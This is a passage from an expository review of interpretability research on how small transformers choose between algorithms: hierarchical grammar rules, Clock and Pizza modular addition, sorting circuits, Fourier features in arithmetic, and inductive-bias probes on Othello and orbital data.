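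All the models answered ordinary questions perfectly. Models trained to repeat only centre-embedded statements strongly favoured the hierarchical rule on the test questions. When the training data contained no centre-embedded statements, none of the models trained from 50 random seeds learned the hierarchical rule.

Qin and colleagues explain this by what predicting a verb requires. In a right-branching statement, the auxiliary comes straight after its subject, so a table of word pairs is enough to choose between "do" and "does". In "The dogs that my unicorn does like do wait", the model has to connect "do" with "dogs" across another noun and verb, which is easier if it tracks phrases. This may also be why Ahuja and colleagues' models needed the loss to include the statement, since a model that only has to repeat an auxiliary can copy it without identifying its subject.

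Small changes to the mixture had large effects:

| Statements to repeat | Result on the test questions |
|---|---|
| All centre-embedded | Strong preference for the hierarchical rule |
| 99% centre-embedded, 1% right-branching | Hierarchical rule much less likely |
| 1% centre-embedded, 99% right-branching | 0% in every run, the linear rule |
| All right-branching | About 25%, no better than guessing |

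The last row does not support the linear rule. Models trained only on right-branching statements learned neither rule for the test sentences, probably because they had never seen a relative clause on a subject. They needed a few centre-embedded statements before they could apply even the linear rule to such sentences.

The tense task gave similar results. Centre-embedded sentences can appear in this task itself, as long as the subject and the distracting noun are both singular or both plural. When 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most runs did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences such as "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled". As the share rose to 50%, most runs followed the hierarchical rule on test sentences of both types, so training on centre-embedded sentences had changed how the models handled right-branching ones.

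### Mixed data and unstable training

Qin and colleagues measured how steady each training run was by its total variation, the average absolute change in test accuracy between checks made every 2,000 steps. A run that scored 0%, 80%, 20% and 90% would have changes of 80, 60 and 70 points, averaging 70. A run that stayed at 0% or at 100% would have a total variation of zero.

Every stable run ended at either 0% or 100%, whatever the mixture of statements. Nearly uniform data usually led to the rule that the dominant statements favour. Mixed data made more runs unstable, and the stable runs were split between the two rules. For example, with 10% right-branching statements, final scores in the stable runs clustered near 0% and near 100%. The seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the examples, so these experiments don't separate their effects.

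Neither the training loss nor accuracy on ordinary questions showed this. On the original dataset, all the runs had similar loss curves, and their accuracy on the test questions fell to 0% at about the time the loss levelled off. Accuracy then began to improve in many runs, and in some it kept swinging even as the learning rate fell. Qin and colleagues argue that the late switch to the hierarchical rule depends on competition between the two types of statement. When one type dominated, models learned the corresponding rule without a long delay.

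An average over seeds can therefore be misleading. A mean score of 75% could come from three models that always follow the hierarchical rule and one that never does, or from four that each follow it inconsistently. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield found the same problem with averages in the image task.

### How many kinds of sentence

Qin and colleagues also varied the number of distinct grammatical trees among the 50,000 statements. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have different words but the same tree, so they count as one. The researchers considered a run committed to a rule if its final score was above 95% or below 5%.

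With only centre-embedded statements, there were three outcomes:

- With fewer than 5 trees, training was stable but the models did not commit to a rule.
- With 5 to 20 trees, test accuracy swung during training.
- With 50 or more trees, the models reliably committed to the hierarchical rule.

The models in the first group had memorised sentence patterns. When all their training statements shared one tree, they applied the hierarchical rule to test sentences with that tree or a similar one, and guessed on very different ones. When the training statements had five different trees, accuracy no longer depended on how closely a test sentence resembled them. As in the regression and Markov chain experiments, more varied training data led models to learn a general rule instead of memorising cases, although the cases here were sentence patterns rather than tasks.

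Variety alone does not favour the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 99% right-branching statements and varied the trees only in the remaining 1%, or 500 statements. The same three outcomes appeared in the same order, but the models trained on the most varied statements committed to the linear rule.

### What is known about the circuits

Qin and colleagues studied only the models' behaviour. Ahuja and colleagues looked inside similar models by searching for attention heads to remove, leaving the other weights unchanged. In one partly trained model that scored 30% on the test questions, removing one set of heads raised the score to 100%. Removing another set lowered it to 0%, while the model still answered ordinary questions perfectly. The same search failed on untrained networks, so it wasn't creating the rules itself.

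The linear subnetwork became detectable after about 6,000 training steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the full model still scored only 5%. Both usually remained detectable until the end of training. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they found no linear subnetwork with any of the 128 search settings they tried. Ambiguous data therefore seem to keep both rules available. However, the search identifies only which heads are enough for each rule, not what they compute. It also found neither subnetwork in models with one head per layer, which still averaged about 70%.

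Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, examined 79 transformers trained to form questions. In 59 of them, at least one early head attended to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model produced the question. The published precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.85 imply that 45 of these 59 models mainly followed the hierarchical rule on the test questions, compared with 8 of the other 20. The attention pattern is therefore informative, but it does not reliably identify the rule a model follows. Li and colleagues identified these heads on ordinary examples, where the main clause's auxiliary is also the first one, so the pattern alone is compatible with either rule.

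Disabling the heads changed average accuracy on the test questions by less than one percentage point. Other heads may compensate, or the pattern may be a by-product of learning the rule. A related experiment by Li and colleagues gives more reason to doubt that such a pattern is the mechanism. They trained models to judge strings of brackets, using data that fit both a counting rule (as many closing brackets as opening ones) and a nesting rule. Two kinds of head that track nesting were more common in models that followed the nesting rule. Replacing the models' attention with uniform attention weakened nesting behaviour in models with one kind but strengthened it in models with the other. None of these studies traced either rule for question formation step by step, as Elhage and colleagues did for the induction head.

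### From artificial grammars to ordinary text

Qin and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for larger models or for training on many tasks at once. Ordinary text also differs in that it isn't fully ambiguous. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) reports that direct evidence for the hierarchical question rule makes up 0.22% of its data, and an earlier estimate for speech to children was below 0.1%. Such evidence is rare, but a corpus of millions of sentences would still contain thousands of examples.

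Pretraining on ordinary text can create a preference for hierarchy. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) summarises work by Mueller and Linzen, who found that models learned to generalise hierarchically more readily when pretraining began with speech to children. Such speech is simpler than most writing, so this result seems to conflict with the idea that models learn the rule from complex sentences. Both findings could hold if simple speech helps in another way, such as by making word categories easier to learn, but the artificial grammar is too small to test that.

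Yang and colleagues trained models on 10 to 100 million words of mostly transcribed speech and simple writing, roughly what a child might encounter. They then tested whether the models preferred a correct question, such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?", to an incorrect one. Across four grammatical phenomena, including question formation, neural models did better than chance after 10 million words, though they improved more slowly than children do. Choosing between two sentences is easier than forming a question, because a model can reject the wrong sentence if it contains an unlikely word sequence. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a hierarchical rule than a high score on McCoy and colleagues' test.

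Removing particular sentences from real text and retraining is a closer equivalent of Qin and colleagues' experiment. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes conflicting results from such work. In two studies, researchers removed direct examples of a construction, but models still learned it, apparently from related constructions. In a third, which added invented words to the training text, models learned from direct examples but not from indirect ones. Filtering a real corpus may leave some evidence behind, whereas a researcher using an artificial grammar knows exactly which sentences remain.

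In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) removed evidence about subject-verb agreement from Wikipedia text by filtering out deeply embedded sentences and those with a noun phrase between subject and verb. They trained some small GPT-2 models only on the filtered text. Others trained first on text in which half the sentences were of the removed types, then on filtered text. On artificial sentence pairs, where chance is 50%, the first group scored 56.0% and the second 61.5%. The direction of this effect agrees with Qin and colleagues' results, but the models did not come close to the all-or-nothing behaviour seen with the artificial grammar. Each training stage used only 50 million tokens, so the small effect may partly reflect limited training.

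The benefit of the earlier evidence also depended on the vocabulary. It did not carry over when Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the same English words different token numbers in the two stages. A model that had learned agreement as a fully abstract rule should have been able to reuse it after learning the new tokens, so these models' knowledge of agreement was apparently still tied to particular words.

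## Addition and sorting: different algorithms from the same data

In the grammar experiments, changing the random seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the examples at once. Studies of addition and sorting control more of these factors, so they show more clearly how far the training data alone determine the algorithm.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With 12 numbers, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on the same problem with 59 numbers. Many of the networks placed the numbers evenly around a circle, but they used it in different ways.

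With 12 numbers, each step around the circle is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, the position of 1. A network stores each point as a cosine and a sine, and adding angles in that form requires multiplying the coordinates of one point by those of the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies together quantities that depend on the input.

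The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is in the direction of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, which is again the position of 1. The midpoint between 6 and 7 is in the direction of 195°, and doubling that gives 390°, which is the same angle as 30°, so the answer is also 1. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. This method needs only absolute values, which feed-forward layers compute easily.

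Let w be the angle of one step. The two algorithms then give a candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. This distance is 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, so the network's confidence is lower for the second sum. The distance is zero when the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, so the midpoint cannot distinguish their sums, 8 and 10.

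No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. The networks reduce these errors by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a Clock network with three circles.

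### What moved networks between Clock and Pizza

Zhong and colleagues changed the architecture while keeping the task the same. They mixed the learned attention weights with constant ones:

attention used = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

At low values of α, networks with circular embeddings mostly used Pizza, and at high values they mostly used Clock. Wider networks switched to Clock at a higher α. Zhong and colleagues think this is because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms, perhaps by using Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

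To classify the networks, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score of the right answer depended on the distance between the two inputs. They also checked whether a small change to either input's embedding had the same effect on the output, as it would in the Pizza algorithm. These measures don't cover every solution, because only about a third of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

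All the networks in the comparison answered every validation example correctly, so accuracy could not show which algorithm each one used. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible input pairs, so there is also no larger set on which Clock and Pizza would be expected to give different answers.

### Are they really different algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the networks differ much less than Zhong and colleagues thought. They studied all the first-layer neurons that respond to one circle as a group, instead of one neuron at a time. Before its nonlinear step, each neuron computes approximately

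cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′)

where θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two inputs, and φ and φ′ are learned shifts. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the group's activity depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which is the Pizza midpoint multiplied by two. The possible activity patterns then form a disc. If the shifts are independent, the group keeps the two points separate, and the patterns form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the two points turns the torus into the disc, so the disc is a simplified version of the same structure.

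Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the disc in both a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues published. In each, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group of neurons. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with learned attention and those with constant attention had very similar distributions of shifts. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side, not added or mixed, usually formed a torus. The researchers conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in the networks they studied.

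*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already described what the two kinds of network have in common. Each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the correct answer is the only one that all the groups strongly favour. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows that a number can be identified from its remainders after several divisions.

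The disagreement is partly about how much detail the description of an algorithm should include. Clock and Pizza networks do the same thing when described in terms of overlapping sets of answers. A more detailed description shows that Zhong and colleagues' two example networks differ in how strongly their output depends on the distance between the inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues checked the feed-forward layer's output for every input to establish that it doubles the angle, but did not explain how it does so. Two networks could therefore both match the Pizza formula but double the angle differently.

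### One sorting task, two kinds of solution

For sorting, the choice of algorithm has clear consequences. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on lists of 16 different whole numbers picked at random from 1 to N. After a separator, the model outputs the numbers from smallest to largest. At each step, it has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than its last output.

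The models had two attention layers, with one head per layer and no position encoding, though one layer is enough for this task. They were all trained on the same lists in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. All of them learned to sort 16 numbers almost perfectly.

Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer from each trained model and measured how many lists it still sorted correctly. Some models, which the researchers call single-stage, were unaffected. Others, which they call two-stage, failed on nearly every list. Almost no models fell in between. Every model failed without its first attention layer.

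Two-stage models sorted longer lists almost perfectly, even though they had trained only on lists of 16. Single-stage models made more errors as the lists grew.

In a single-stage model, most of the attention usually falls on the right number, but some falls on several slightly larger ones. At the training length, an average of about 3.6 numbers received more than 4% of the attention, compared with about 1.5 per layer in two-stage models. The single-stage model often gives the right answer even when another number receives the most attention. Gatmiry and colleagues therefore think that attention gathers a few candidates and the feed-forward layers choose among them.

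### Why longer lists are harder

Longer lists contain numbers that are closer together. If a list has K of the N possible numbers, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is (N + 1)/(K + 1). The chance that the number immediately after a given one is also in the list is (K − 1)/(N − 1), leaving aside the highest possible number, which has no successor. With 512 possible numbers:

| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Chance that the next whole number is present |
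|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30 | 3% |
| 64 | 8 | 12% |
| 256 | 2 | 50% |
| 512 | 1 | 100% |

More than a third of the 16-number training lists contain at least one gap of 1. But long runs of consecutive numbers almost never appear in training, and single-stage models fail on them.

Gatmiry and colleagues trained models on lists of 32 numbers from 1 to 256, then tested them on lists of 32 consecutive numbers in random order. Such a list has a probability of about 10⁻³⁹, so none of the models would have seen one in training. Two-stage models sorted these lists perfectly, while single-stage models chose the right next number 89% of the time, or about three errors per list. Average loss on the training data barely reflects this weakness because the inputs that reveal it almost never occur there.

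Gatmiry and colleagues reduced the problem by training on lists of 64 numbers, after which even single-stage models handled consecutive numbers perfectly. But large gaps are rarer in longer lists, and models of both kinds became worse at jumping across them. Models trained on lists of fewer than 16 numbers saw few small gaps, and none of them, not even the two-stage ones, sorted the longest lists perfectly.

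### How the two layers divide the work

In two-stage models, the first attention layer mainly handles small gaps and the second mainly handles larger ones. When Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second layer, most two-stage models still output the right number whenever the gap was 1, although they could no longer sort whole lists. At larger gaps, the first layer attended less to the unsorted list and more to the separator and the numbers already sorted.

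To see which layer controlled the answer, the researchers also forced one layer at a time to attend to a number of their choice and counted how often the model then produced that number. For the first layer, they changed only the path that bypasses the second layer. At a gap of 1, either intervention could change the answer, but how often it did so varied widely between models. At a gap of 20, redirecting the first layer had almost no effect, while redirecting the second nearly always made the model produce the chosen number.

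At intermediate gaps, the layers seem to work together. Suppose the model has just output 40, and the list also contains 43, 47 and 90. If the first layer attends to 47, it can pass 47 on as an upper limit, so the second layer only has to search between 40 and 47.

To test this idea, Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to various numbers when the current number was 250. The second layer's attention usually settled between 250 and the chosen number, and moved up as that number increased. It levelled off at about 300, as if limits too far away had no effect. The pattern didn't hold when the chosen number was very close to 250, so it can't explain how two-stage models sort the most crowded lists. The first layer's ability to handle small gaps is more likely to explain that.

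### Initial weights decide which solution forms

Gatmiry and colleagues could choose the solution by making one layer's initial weights slightly larger than the other's. Initial weights are random, and their scale is the standard deviation of the distribution they come from. The researchers trained 100 models for each setting, on 16 numbers from 1 to 128:

| Scale of first layer | Scale of second layer | Two-stage models |
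|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a layer with larger initial weights also has larger gradients and develops first. If the first layer learns to sort before the second has become useful, little error remains to train the second. This resembles the competition between circuits in Gibson and colleagues' Markov chain models. But Gatmiry and colleagues didn't slow down one layer's learning to test whether speed matters, so its role here is still a hypothesis.

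The data also affected which solution the models learned. With equal initial scales, nearly all models were single-stage with 64 possible numbers, and most were two-stage with 512. More possible numbers probably make neighbouring values harder for one attention layer to tell apart. Widening the model had the opposite effect. With 256 possible numbers, every model with embeddings of size 32 was two-stage, and none with embeddings of size 80 was. The data and the architecture therefore set how likely each solution is, and when neither solution is strongly favoured, the initial weights determine which one the model learns.

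Using only one layer was linked to failing on long lists only in models with a single attention head per layer. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave models two heads per layer, all of them sorted longer lists well, including those that didn't use their second layer. A model with one layer and two heads did too. Among four-layer models with one head per layer, only those that relied on the first layer alone failed.

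### Simpler solutions don't always generalise better

In the sorting task, the models that used fewer layers did worse on longer lists, even though many researchers expect training to favour simple solutions and expect those solutions to work better on new kinds of input. But when Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture only to find the smallest number in a list, the single-stage models did better on longer lists than the two-stage ones.

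The lists in this task could contain duplicates. Two-stage models did poorly when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in long lists. Single-stage models did better in that case but worse with some kinds of duplicates. One possible reason for their weakness with duplicates is that the attention given to copies of the same number adds up. If the second-smallest number occurs n times, the minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if its score before softmax is more than log n higher than each copy's score. The margin has to exceed 2.3 for 10 copies and 4.6 for 100 copies. A second layer may help produce such margins.

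The third task was making change by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits. As in sorting, models that relied more on the second layer tended to generalise better, but the link was weaker, and the models formed a continuous range instead of two separate groups.

How well a solution generalises therefore depends on which rare inputs it gets wrong and whether those inputs become common in the new setting. The number of attention layers does not predict this, and it is only one measure of simplicity. A single-stage sorting model might be more complex by another measure, such as the local learning coefficient, if its feed-forward layers need a complicated rule to choose between candidates.

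### What pretraining contributes to addition

Language models learn about numbers from ordinary text before any specific training on arithmetic. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that this changes how the models add. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260, written in ordinary language, and it answered 99.7% of new sums correctly.

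The model represented numbers partly through Fourier features, which are waves along the number line that repeat at a fixed interval. A wave with a period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and a wave with a period of 10 can identify the last digit. Waves with long periods give only a rough idea of a number's size. To add 15 and 93, the model can combine an estimate near 108 with the information that the answer ends in 8. The estimate only has to be good enough to rule out 98 and 118.

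Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering long or short waves out of the output of each kind of layer:

| Waves removed | Accuracy after filtering feed-forward layers | Accuracy after filtering attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 35.9% | 99.1% |
| Periods of about 10 or less | 98.1% | 78.4% |

The feed-forward layers therefore mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention helps more with the last digit. The errors fit this account. The model was often wrong by 10, 50 or 100 without long waves in the feed-forward layers, and usually wrong by less than 6 without short waves in attention.

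The same architecture reached only 94.4% accuracy when trained on addition from random initial weights. It had no clear short-period waves and often missed the answer by one. GPT-2-small reached 54% when trained from scratch. The researchers then gave it the token embeddings from a pretrained model, kept them fixed, and started all the other weights at random. Accuracy rose to 100% with each of five random seeds.

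This experiment shows that pretraining can affect which algorithm a model learns later by supplying useful representations, even without the pretrained layers above them. It doesn't show that the waves alone are responsible, because the pretrained embeddings also contain other information about numbers. Replacing only the periodic part of the embeddings would test this more specifically.

### Many narrow rules instead of one algorithm

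In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) regard Fourier features as only part of the explanation. They studied four language models, including Llama3-8B, without fine-tuning them on arithmetic. They found that the models add and subtract using a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a narrow rule, rather than a single procedure for each operation.

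One neuron in Llama3-8B responds strongly to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of the correct answer, 158, but also the scores of 157 and 159. Other neurons respond to features such as whether an input is even. Each neuron raises the correct answer's score only a little, but the model chooses that answer because more neurons raise its score than raise the score of any other number.

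About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule they had defined. Removing all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems that rule applied to by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and reduced it less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero because other rules still supported the right answer.

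The heuristics need not conflict with Zhou and colleagues' account. A neuron that favours a range of answers supplies an estimate of size, and one that favours answers with a certain remainder serves the same function as a short wave. The two groups disagree more about whether to call the collection an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues also drew their list of rules from patterns that people can recognise, so a different list might have suggested a more unified method. They add that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

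Saved versions of Pythia-6.9B show no sign that the heuristics replaced an earlier algorithm in a sudden switch like those in the image and Markov chain experiments. The first version that was good at arithmetic, from step 23,000 of 143,000, already relied on heuristics. More of the neurons used by the final model appeared as training continued. At each stage examined, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. However, an earlier method could have existed before the model was good enough to test.

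### Which statistics of text produce number features

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced the periodic features to the text. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text and found features with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every kind of model. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the text has the same periods, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

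But a model with a strong wave can't necessarily use it. Numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 4 may have different average embeddings but vary so much within each group that the groups overlap. Fu and colleagues therefore trained a simple linear classifier to read a number's remainder from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 on the transformer's embeddings for remainders after division by 10. A recurrent network trained on the same text had an even stronger wave with a period of 10, but the classifier did no better than chance on its embeddings.

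They then altered the text and trained the same transformer architecture again:

| Change to the training text | How well the classifier could read remainders |
|---|---|
| None | Well |
| At most eight numbers per sequence | Well |
| Sequences of 64 tokens | Well |
| At most two numbers per sequence | Much worse for remainders after division by 5 and 10 |
| Numbers exchanged between different texts | Much worse |
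| Each number replaced by a random one, with overall frequencies unchanged | At chance |

The waves remained in all these conditions, so how often each number occurs is enough to produce them. Usable remainders, however, depend on which words and other numbers appear nearby.

Similar statistics shape how models represent other concepts. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the time between them. They prove that this symmetry causes the word embeddings of the months to form a circle. The circle can remain even if no sentence mentions two months, which they explain by an underlying variable that affects many words at once. This variable could be the time of year, which also affects how often people mention snow or harvests. *Group-Invariant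 Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, such as those between musical chords.

Models can also learn number features from addition itself, depending on how the tokeniser splits numbers. Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on addition. When numbers took up several tokens of up to three digits each, the model had to calculate each output token modulo 1,000, and it developed circular representations much like those in the Clock and Pizza networks. When each number was a single token, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, several strategies worked, and the representations depended on the optimiser. Zhou and colleagues' finding that training from scratch doesn't produce Fourier features may therefore apply only to some tokenisers and optimisers.

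## Measuring bias through follow-up training and repeated runs

Most of the experiments so far compare a model with algorithms that researchers chose in advance, for example by fitting a Markov chain model's output as a mixture of four algorithms. This approach can't reveal an algorithm missing from the list. Singh and colleagues would have missed the hybrid method their image networks used if they had tested only for in-context learning and pure memory.

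Kawata and colleagues looked for the two kinds of error that their theory predicted, so any other shortcut would have appeared only as unexplained mistakes. They call for ways to measure "richer classes of algorithmic biases" than the choice between induction and a shortcut. Two newer methods partly do this, one by training a finished model further and the other by comparing models from separate training runs.

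### The inductive bias probe

A small dataset never fully determines a rule, so every learner has to extrapolate. Its inductive bias is the way it tends to extrapolate. To measure this bias, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, treat a pretrained model as a learning algorithm. They train it further on many tiny datasets and examine the functions it learns.

The researchers first have to postulate a state, meaning the facts that should determine every correct answer. In the board game Othello, the state is the arrangement of pieces on the board, which different orders of moves can produce. The probe then works as follows:

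1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train a copy of the pretrained model to predict the labels of 100 move sequences.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new labels and a fresh copy, for 100 datasets in all.

Two measures summarise the results. Writing m(x) for a copy's prediction on input x, and φ(x) for the state of x, they are

R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

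D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

R-IB is high if inputs with the same state get the same prediction. D-IB is high if inputs with different states get different predictions.

Suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line, and R and L move it one step right or left. The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, while RR ends at position 3. Four copies of a model might give these predictions:

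| Copy | R (position 2) | RRL (position 2) | RR (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three of the four copies give R and RRL the same prediction, so R-IB for this pair is 0.75. Two copies give R and RR the same prediction, so D-IB for that pair is 0.5. Random labels match half the time, so even a perfect learner would average 0.5 on D-IB. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The probe needs both measures because a model that always predicts 0 would score perfectly on R-IB.

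### Results on a line and on a board

Vafa and colleagues pretrained five kinds of network to predict the next move. The networks' top predictions were always legal on a line with five positions, and legal more than 99% of the time in Othello. Their probe scores were much less impressive:

| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
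| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Long short-term memory network, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Comparing the two transformers separates the effect of pretraining from the effect of the architecture. Pretraining on Othello games left R-IB about the same and lowered D-IB, so the transformer became more likely to treat different boards alike. Vafa and colleagues suspected that it was grouping boards with the same legal moves, because next-move prediction rewards predicting legal moves. Consistent with this, D-IB was lower for different boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than for boards with different legal moves (0.63). All five networks showed a gap in this direction on both tasks.

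A model with a low score may still have learned something about the board. When the researchers trained the transformers to judge which colour had more pieces, the pretrained one reached 95.6% accuracy and the one without pretraining 75.4%. The scores depend on the follow-up training. When each dataset had 500 examples instead of 10, the pretrained transformer's R-IB on Othello fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85. Scores are therefore comparable only between models that went through the same procedure.

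### Orbits without gravity

For planetary motion, Vafa and colleagues pretrained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). The postulated state consisted of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Because these outputs were continuous, the probe measured how closely the predictions for one input matched those for another, and compared the result with that of a learner that had access to the true state. The transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for similar ones.

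The researchers also trained the model to predict the strength of gravity and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The true strength is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the predictions came from a simple learner given the true state, the search found the correct law all five times. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal rules. But a formula search always returns a formula, so the five results may be poor fits to inaccurate predictions rather than rules that the model follows.

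The problem may come from how the coordinates were tokenized rather than from the orbits themselves. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. Neighbouring bins start out as unrelated as distant ones, so the model has to learn from the data which bins are close together. In the published model, a linear readout of the token embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, which makes distances hard to calculate.

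In a simpler experiment with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the unexplained share of the variance, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to V^1.33 / D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of data. Doubling the number of bins therefore multiplies it by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. They also report that transformers given continuous coordinates and noisy training contexts learned to fit ellipses to orbits, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. When they restricted attention to the most recent positions, the models represented forces instead. Transformers can therefore learn different algorithms from the same orbits, depending on how the positions are represented in the input and how many past positions the model can use.

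### Whether further training alters the evidence

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object that fine-tuning changes the representations it is supposed to test. Their alternative, PhyIP, keeps the pretrained network frozen and trains only a linear readout of its internal activity. They test the readout on simulations outside the training range. Its correlations with the correct physical quantities exceeded 0.90 with frozen networks, but could fall to about 0.05 after fine-tuning. When they repeated the orbital experiment, fine-tuning made the deeper layers discard speed and distance and rely on mass, which stays constant along an orbit.

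Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. The networks had not learned to predict a supernova simulation well, but fine-tuning the whole network still produced apparently accurate energy estimates.

Vafa and colleagues had already given a reason to prefer further training over a readout, which is that many descriptions of the state may be readable from a network's activity, and a readout can't show which of them the network uses. They also want to know what a model learns next, so their definition counts a change during fine-tuning as part of the result. The objection is stronger if the aim is to learn which algorithm the model used before fine-tuning. A readout doesn't settle that either, because a network may contain enough information to calculate a force without using the force to predict an orbit.

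Both methods still require the researcher to guess what to test. PhyIP needs a named physical quantity, and Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can only test a state someone has proposed. The probe requires a list of possible states instead of algorithms. For example, the researchers found the legal-move explanation for Othello only because they thought to test it.

Comparing pretrained and untrained networks with the probe can show what pretraining contributed, but not which property of the data was responsible. Identifying that property requires pretraining on different data. Vafa and colleagues varied the line in the pretraining data from two to five positions and found that the bias towards the true position weakened as the line grew longer. Longer lines also make the task harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one property of the data.

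### Extracting an algorithmic core

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, starts from a task and looks for whatever part of the model's activity the task depends on. An algorithmic core is a small set of directions in a layer's activity that is enough for the task, that the model can't do without, and that recurs in independently trained models. The extraction has three steps:

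1. Record the layer's activity on many inputs as a matrix H, with the average subtracted.
2. Calculate how much a small change in activity in each direction would affect the task's outputs, and collect these sensitivities in a matrix J.
3. Apply singular value decomposition to HJᵀ, which ranks combinations of activity and sensitivity, and use the strongest few to define the core.

In a simple case, a direction's score is its activity multiplied by its effect on the output. If three directions have activities of 10, 1 and 0 and effects of 0, 5 and 9, their scores are 0, 5 and 0, so only the second belongs to the core.

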